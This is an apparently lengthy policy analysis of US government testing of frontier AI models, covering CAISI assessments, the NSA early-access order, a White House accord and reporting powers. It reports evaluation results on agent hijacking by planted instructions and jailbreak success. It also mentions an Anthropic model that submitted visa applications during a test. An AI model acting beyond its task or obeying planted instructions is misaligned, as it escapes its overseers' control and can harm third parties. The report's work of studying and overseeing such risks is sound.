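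The protection is weaker for the Center's own results, because Exemption 4 covers only information an agency obtained from someone else. If the Center finds that a model completed 20 steps of a simulated attack, it produced that result itself. The government could argue that releasing the result would reveal something the developer had supplied, or it could classify the result if disclosure would damage national security.

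The Center would have an easier argument for confidentiality under a CRADA. The CRADA statute forbids disclosure of a partner's trade secrets and confidential business information. It also lets the laboratory protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner. Whether the May 2026 agreements are CRADAs may therefore matter a good deal, though it would matter less if a proposed statutory confidentiality rule for the Center were enacted.

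All of these laws mainly concern disclosure to the public, so they give a developer less protection against sharing within the government. The Center belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can restrict exports of a model, and staff from several agencies take part in the tests. A developer that wanted to keep its results from regulators would have to negotiate for that, and there is no public sign that any developer has obtained such an agreement.

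### What the Center has published

NIST has not published a list of the more than 40 evaluations the Center had completed by May 2026. Apart from two joint tests with UK AISI under the Biden administration, most of the published detailed assessments are of Chinese models. Two of these assessments show what the Center can do and how reliable its numbers are.

The first compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, of September 2025, gives the main results:

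- On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their way. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
- With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
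- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind." That is fair for cyber tasks but not for every kind of task, a distinction missing from the press release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, lists scores for most of the same models. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American score was 90.2% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89%. On one set of high school mathematics problems, all three DeepSeek models beat or came within eight points of Anthropic's Opus 4.

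The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is worded more cautiously, with "probably" before several of its main findings. To check its setup, the Center first reproduced two results that Z.ai had reported. It then compared the model with stronger American ones on nine capability benchmarks, five of which appear below.

| Benchmark and what it measures | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
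| ExploitBench: turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

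GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark and 36 points behind on PortBench, a private benchmark the Center built. The two benchmarks test different skills, so some of the difference between these gaps may be real. But models are often trained on public test questions, which can raise their scores. This is less likely with PortBench because its questions are private. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 also did much worse than Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

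To combine results from many benchmarks, the Center used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results. For the overall ranking, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The Center reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. The method can compare models that did not all take the same tests. But a single number can't show that a model is good at mathematics and bad at hacking, so the Center made a separate ranking for cyber ability.

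By these rankings, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In its May assessment of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST had estimated the overall American lead at roughly eight months.

The safeguards results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which the Center asked it to build working attacks without the malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. The Center tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. That reflects how people would normally use each model, but it means the results compare a model on its own with models that have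 added safeguards.

The Center could measure the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own, but it could compare that model with the full abilities of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 only because their American developers had agreed to provide access without the usual filters.

### The deleted announcement and the pause in publication

Within a week of the May 2026 agreements, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website and gave no explanation. On 11 May the link led to an error message and later to the Center's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Center's news list had no entry for the agreements in early June.

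Deleting an announcement does not cancel an agreement, and nothing suggests that the companies or the Center withdrew. Two sources familiar with the Center's work said in July that it was still testing frontier models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the Center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The pause reportedly came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Center was expected to keep testing models and to share results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the main points.

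Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let the Center publish "to the extent possible," and cited its work on flaws in DeepSeek's models.

Three weeks later, on 17 July, the Center published the GLM-5.2 assessment, which it had completed on 8 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so it was not an old page released by oversight. On 23 July, the Center and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

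So a complete ban on publishing assessments cannot have been in force throughout July. Perhaps officials lifted the pause, or it never covered Chinese models, or they approved these two reports as exceptions. The last two explanations fit the evidence a little better, because both July reports are about Chinese developers and no assessment devoted to an American model was published. Publishing a Chinese model's weaknesses also does the administration little harm and supports its case for American technology.

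But the Center may have stopped testing even Chinese models for political censorship. Its December 2025 assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, against 7% in English. The GLM-5.2 report has no such test. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. He noted that the AI Action Plan had asked the Center to conduct this kind of evaluation and publish it "as appropriate." He also asked why the department had removed the May announcement and why the Center's reports had been blocked, and requested an answer by 1 September.

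The Center was still not publishing its research in November, according to Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. That description seems accurate for assessments of particular models from August on. In November NIST still featured GLM-5.2 under news on the Center's page. But the description is too broad if it includes guidance. The Center helped publish the incident practices in October, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift," the extra help that a model gives someone with a dangerous task, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

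Some findings can reach the public through partners. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the Center, along with results for about 30 frontier models. FedScoop reported that the models generally got about half the questions right, and that they usually answered even when they recognized that the information could be used for harm. A partner can describe its own work, but it can't replace the Center's reports on unreleased models.

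No statute requires the Center to publish, so a president's staff can stop publication with a phone call, and outsiders may learn of the intervention only from the press.

### Trust and leverage

Developers may cooperate more with voluntary testing than they would with a legal requirement. A developer compelled to take part would have reason to hand over the minimum, as late as possible and through its lawyers. Under the agreements, companies have given the Center unreleased models and switched off safeguards for it. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised the Center in the Nextgov/FCW report as the right place for government to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis." OpenAI had called for a stronger Center in early June, according to Gizmodo. Companies naturally prefer a tester that can't punish them, but their support also makes them more likely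 to keep sharing models.

Testing by agreement is also faster than regulation, because the Center can change a test when a new model appears without the months of notice and comment that a regulation normally takes. NIST said it drafted the May agreements to be flexible for this reason. The Kimi K3 assessment came out seven days after the model's release.

Access by agreement depends on the developer's willingness. Any company can decline, and neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement names Meta, for example. A developer that signs can still bargain over which version the Center sees and for how long, and developers have less reason to sign if testing could reveal something they want to hide. The Center might also hesitate to publish a damaging report on a company whose next model it hopes to test. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, but anyone designing such a body should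 expect the pressure.

Transformer makes a related complaint, that nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to the Center. Its main example is the Commerce Department's decision in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center had apparently tested a model only days earlier, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do, but the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, which senior political figures fought over. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the Center.

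The second example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer chooses whom to credit in its reports and the Center may have passed on findings that neither side made public. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, so if it really has more influence, the cause is probably its larger budget and staff and its closer ties to the rest of its government. The comparison supports giving the Center more resources at least as much as it supports giving it the power to compel.

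More money would not get the government access to a model whose developer refuses. The developer would need a legal duty or some other reason to cooperate, and the possibility of regulation may already be such a reason. The May agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring companies to clear new models before release. The order Trump signed in June instead asked companies to give the government access voluntarily, up to 30 days before a wider release.

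## Early access under the White House arrangements of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, opened a second voluntary route to early access, alongside the Center's own agreements. The order covers only hacking ability and gives the main decisions to the NSA. In the autumn the White House added a temporary task force and an accord with six companies. Both mostly concern how developers control their models and report incidents.

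### The procedure in section 3

Section 3 of the White House order makes three officials responsible for setting up a five-step procedure within 60 days: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of CISA.

1. The three officials build a classified benchmark that measures the cyber abilities of AI models. They consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST.
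2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." The director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, even while the model is still under development.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to this access.
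5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners. The idea is to give defenders a head start, and another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that need such tools.

The order is vague about who makes the decision in the third step. It makes the NSA's director responsible for the threshold, but for an individual model it only lets developers "engage the Federal Government." In practice the NSA almost certainly decides, since it sets the threshold and is involved in the test. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) also reads the order as giving the NSA's director the final decision.

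The order provides no way for a developer that disagreed to appeal, and under its last section, it creates no right enforceable against the government. So a developer couldn't rely on the order in court to hold officials to the 30 days or to the promised confidentiality, although the Trade Secrets Act would still protect its secrets.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nobody may read the section "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This concession is limited. The disclaimer covers only section 3, so an agency can still use its powers under other laws, and a later order could drop the disclaimer. The president also could not have created a licensing system without a statute. The clause is mainly useful to a developer's lawyers, who can point to it if an official cites section 3 as grounds for a demand.

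### The May draft and the Center's part

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The order he signed 12 days later was nearly identical to the draft Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). BGR found two notable differences, both in section 3.

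The government's early-access window fell from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. Thirty days is probably enough to run an existing benchmark, since the Center and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. The schedule is much tighter if testers find something unexpected and have to design new tests for it.

The second difference is that the draft had the three lead officials consult the director of NIST directly, while the signed order has them consult the commerce secretary "through" that director. Neither the secretary nor the director gets a vote, but the change gives the department's political head a formal role in the process and presumably more control over what NIST tells the other agencies.

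The order does not mention the Center. Under the AI Action Plan, the Center was to lead national security evaluations, but the order gives the NSA the decisive judgment on cyber risks. Commerce and NIST have a consulting role in designing the benchmark and the framework, but they are not among those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

The Center keeps its agreements with developers and can go on testing models for cyber abilities. It also remains the more natural place for work on biology and chemistry, which the classified benchmark doesn't cover. But if the Center finds that a model has dangerous cyber abilities, that finding no longer has any particular consequence, whereas the same finding by the NSA makes the model a covered frontier model. A developer with an agreement may also have to prepare the same model for two groups of testers, unless the agencies share their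 access.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April. Under section 3, the government's window opens on 30 January at the earliest, 30 days before the release to the banks and utilities, regardless of the public release date.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2026 or early January 2027 | The developer asks whether the model is a covered frontier model. The order sets no deadline for an answer, so it makes sense to ask early |
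| 30 January | Earliest start of the government's access |
| 30 January to 1 March | Government tests; the developer and the government agree on the partners |
| 1 March | Release to the partners; the window closes |
| 1 April | Release to the public, for which the order prescribes nothing |

Since the limit is "up to" 30 days, the developer could offer ten days of access, starting on 19 February. It could also skip the partner stage and release the model to the public on 1 March. The order would then give no date to count back from, so officials would presumably have to use the public release date instead.

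The order sets no penalty for a developer that skips the window entirely. The NSA can't fine the developer, delay the launch, or use section 3 to obtain the model. But the developer loses the chance to learn what the NSA's testers would have found, and it loses its say in any joint selection of partners. It may also annoy officials who have power over its exports or federal contracts, which is probably the main reason to comply.

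### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a rough version of this process before the framework existed. On 25 June 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch.

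OpenAI agreed and announced a limited preview the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners were to get access and that chief executive Sam Altman had told employees the government was approving them one customer at a time. Altman said publicly that he didn't mind extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that the company believes this level of government oversight should not become a permanent standard, partly because it would keep new tools from cybersecurity professionals and other users who could benefit from them.

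The delay lasted about two weeks. DW (2026), citing Axios, reported that the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. The public release followed on 9 July. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). This is some evidence that the review improved the model, but OpenAI has good reason to flatter its reviewers, and outsiders can't tell how much the changes mattered without a list of them.

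Accounts differ on how voluntary the delay was. OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and Fortune (2026) notes that the company described its situation as voluntary. When the restrictions ended, a White House official disputed that the administration had given a "green light," saying OpenAI needed no permission (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI had also just seen a possible alternative to voluntary delay, an export control order of 12 June that led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for all users (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

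No official appears to have cited a statute for the request. Executive Order 14409 fit the request poorly, because it provides for government access before partners receive a model, whereas here the government held back the public release while partners were already using the model. The order also describes a joint selection of partners, not approval of each customer. The two offices that made the request exist to advise the president and coordinate policy, and Congress gave neither any power over the launch of a commercial product.

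Officials don't need a statute to ask a company to do something voluntarily. If the White House official was right that OpenAI didn't need permission, the request needed no legal basis, and OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

A request backed by a threat can be unlawful. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress speech. The case concerned a New York financial regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the gun-rights group. Judges consider, among other things, the official's tone and power over the company, and whether the company took the message as a threat. OpenAI might have been able to argue that it was coerced, but it would first have had to show that releasing a model is protected speech, which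 is unsettled. It would also have had to sue the government while preparing to sell shares to the public.

The case never came close to reaching a court. Pompilio refers readers to Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein's analysis of the order, "AI Governance by Phone Call," a title that fits GPT-5.6 better than it fits the order.

### Secrecy and outside assessors

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that the three departments finished their framework on time, at the start of August, and that talks on the next steps were under way. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Companies that took part in the talks may know its terms, but a smaller developer, a hospital hoping to become a trusted partner or a member of Congress has little information beyond section 3, which is less than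 a page long.

There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A realistic hacking test may use unpatched flaws, or techniques that the NSA has learned from foreign intelligence services, and publishing it would give these to attackers. Developers could also train on published questions, and one that knew both the questions and the threshold could easily tune a model to score just under the threshold and avoid the designation.

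The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party able to catch errors. A standard set too low would burden ordinary models, and one set too high would let dangerous models through without a designation. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may value a model for the same abilities that make the model dangerous. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but those limits are presumably in the unpublished framework.

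The Federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are nonprofit institutions that do research for the government under long-term contracts. Many of their staff can already work with classified material, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government buys cloud services in a similar way, with an independent assessor examining a service before officials authorize it.

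This would help with technical errors more than with conflicts of interest, because the centers are independent of developers but not of the government departments that fund them. The NSA itself sponsors one of the Federation's examples, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor would also use up part of a 30-day window, which the Federation considers manageable. It would be easier to manage if assessors mainly reviewed the benchmark and the threshold in advance and checked only a sample of the decisions on individual models.

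The Federation's other proposal has fewer drawbacks. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. The reasons for keeping a benchmark secret don't apply to these criteria, because telling a regional power company how to qualify wouldn't help a hacker. Publishing the criteria would also make it harder for officials to favor particular companies. The GPT-5.6 case was an early sign of how much this could matter, since for two weeks the government's choices determined which businesses could use OpenAI's best model.

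### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a statement of principles that Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies include Meta, which the Center's announcements of testing agreements didn't name, but not Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement in May. Mascellino (2026) calls the accord voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

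Each company that signed the White House AI accord commits to four layers of controls. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (Western Journal, 2026) reproduces the wording. The signatories then met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, which are listed in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

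| Layer | Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that they don't hack systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
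| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord does not give the government access to models. The auditor works with the company and reports to a committee of its board, and none of the four commitments requires showing the results to the Center or the NSA. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore hire auditors of very different quality, give them different amounts of access, and both claim to have complied.

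In December the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. Common standards would make the audits easier to compare. But if the companies write the standards their own auditors use, they will be tempted to choose ones they already meet. The Center would be an obvious body to help, since its parent agency's job is to develop voluntary standards with industry.

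The accord itself is not legally enforceable, and Trump has called it "morally binding." It might still have legal effects through laws against deception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and it has long used this power against businesses that broke their own privacy promises. Under the accord, the companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, so a company that advertised its compliance but never hired an auditor would risk FTC action. The Securities and Exchange Commission could bring a similar case against a company that misled its investors. A deception case over the board committee would be hard to bring, because a company that promised only to aim for a meeting has not obviously lied if the meeting is delayed.

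The accord also says that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Companies that have already paid for auditors and internal teams would lose little from such a law, and might welcome one that imposed the same costs on their competitors.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Part of the Super Intelligence Force's job is to follow up on the accord. When Trump announced the Force on 4 October, he said it would also consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Its term is 120 days, so it ends on 12 February 2027.

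CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the task force's leaders divided the work. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael of the Pentagon leads a committee on reporting and response. Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor is responsible for critical infrastructure, and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson is responsible for law enforcement. The task force will also have the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology write a report on the risks of AI, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability." According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House said the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

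Michael's committee matters most for evaluation. It is to work out how developers should warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The Force's first case, in which an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, shows the kind of event it is concerned with. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility."

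It's not clear what a presidential task force could do if a developer notified the government late, because it can't create a legal duty to notify or a penalty for delay. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Both have enforcement powers, but they would have to show that the company had broken an existing law, for example by deceiving its customers about a breach. A developer that found a serious fault in an unreleased model and kept quiet about it might well not have broken any law.

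The Justice Department has since set up its own task force. A memorandum dated 13 October and announced on 5 November makes it the main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force will also coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, develop guidance for prosecutors and advise on proposed legislation, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force could make prosecutions more consistent, but the memorandum creates no new offenses and does not provide for testing models.

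By early December the Force's most concrete public result was the set of dates for the accord. Neither the risk report nor the protocol for early warnings seems to have been published. The companies' last deadline is 31 January. Unless Trump extends the Force's term, it will then have 12 days left to find out whether the companies kept their promises.

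## Requiring developers to hand over information

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies against delayed notification and told them that disclosing incidents was "not optional." Its full statement, printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cites no statute and sets no penalty. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), from the same month, includes "Notify Government" among its voluntary practices. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves what to report and when (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

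Some existing statutes let the government compel answers, mainly the Defense Production Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act, though Congress wrote neither with AI in mind. Emil Michael, one of the Force's leaders, said on 4 November that the Force would set out the laws that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two," according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. It isn't clear whether it did.

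### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize American industry for the Korean War. Its best-known provisions let the president finance production and put government orders ahead of other customers'. Section 705 lets the president collect the information needed to use those powers (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, 50 U.S.C. 4555).

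Under section 705, the president may "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" obtain information from any person, require reports and records, inspect books and property, and take sworn testimony. The demand must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the act. In 2003 Congress specified that this authority covers gathering information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense.

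If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a court to order compliance and then to punish continued refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI developer, but the prison term gives executives a reason to take a demand seriously.

Before the government demands information from a company, an authorized official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. If the company asks for confidential treatment, officials can't publish its answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm the national defense.

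Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS, its export control agency. BIS normally uses it to survey an industry about its employment, suppliers, finances and production. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was holding back 3D printing in defense production, according to Newsroom America.

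### The reporting duty of 2023 and the proposed rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the act for AI. Section 4.2(a) of the order directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models." These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's requirements covered:

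- training activities, and the protection of the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws, and what the company had done about them

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. By September, major AI developers and computing providers had submitted their first answers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. This was apparently the first time the federal government had compelled frontier developers to report on their safety tests.

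On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a rule in the Federal Register (89 FR 73612) that would have made this survey quarterly.

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same applied to acquiring a computing cluster with a peak of more than 10^20 operations per second and fast internal connections.
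2. BIS would send questions on the subjects in the executive order.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, or seven to clarify a complete one.
4. If the company later had nothing to report, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a modest burden for businesses that can afford such a cluster.

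President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, a little over three months after the comment period closed. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not finalized in mid-November 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports but couldn't repeal section 705. BIS's general authority to run surveys comes from an older order, Executive Order 13603 of 2012, so a new survey of AI developers would not necessarily need a new executive order.

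### How much computing the threshold represents

The time a training run takes to reach the threshold depends on the cluster's peak speed and how much of that speed it achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable figure for a large run.

time = 10^26 operations / (10^20 operations per second × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

A reportable run could take about 29 days, so a developer could start and finish one between two quarterly deadlines. This is a good reason to require notice of planned runs as well as completed ones.

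Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2024, can perform up to roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster at the threshold would need about 100,000 of them. The Memphis data center that xAI opened in 2024 started with about that many. The H100 is rated twice as fast at 8-bit precision. BIS didn't specify which rating to use, so a cluster of 60,000 chips could have been above or below the threshold, depending on the rating.

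For a conventional language model, a common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Training Llama 3.1 took a little over a third as many operations as the threshold. BIS wrote in 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," citing data from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch later estimated that several models from 2025 crossed it, including xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations each, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at more than 10^26. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so the estimates could easily be off by a factor of two.

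Computing power is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, so it is a convenient basis for deciding who has to report, but it is a rougher guide to how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. BIS would have had to update its threshold regularly, as the 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to do.

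### Whether section 705 is in force

The Defense Production Act needs periodic renewal. It was in force in early December 2026, but Congress had renewed it for only a few months at a time.

| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act lapsed. A law of November 2025 extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The annual defense act, passed in December 2025, had already moved the date to 30 September 2026 |
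| 30 September 2026 | A temporary spending law of 2 September 2026 moved the date to 11 December |
| 11 December 2026 | Congress had to act again |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records the November extension, and its 2026 update records the December one. The latest date comes from the text of a bill from early August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the spending measure became law in September.

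Congress could include another extension in a year-end spending package or a further stopgap spending bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) considers both to be among the likely outcomes. In June, Representative Gary Palmer proposed a longer extension, to 2031 (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

If the act lapses, section 705 may remain in force for two more years. It gives the president power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter." But the act's expiry clause exempts certain sections by number, and section 705 isn't among them, so a company could argue that it lapses with the rest. The government would answer that this reading makes the two-year extension meaningless, and courts usually avoid such readings.

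The government probably has the better argument that the section survives, but even then it could demand information only to help enforce or administer the act. Officials could investigate violations from before the lapse, but they would find it harder to justify a new survey of AI developers, because most of the powers the survey would serve have expired.

### Continuous reporting under a survey power

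Critics of the 2023 order argued that it stretched section 705 too far. A survey normally describes an industry at one moment, whereas the order required information "on an ongoing basis" and the BIS rule had no end date. The requirement to define the scope and purpose of each inquiry does seem to suit a single study better than an ongoing duty to report, especially as BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

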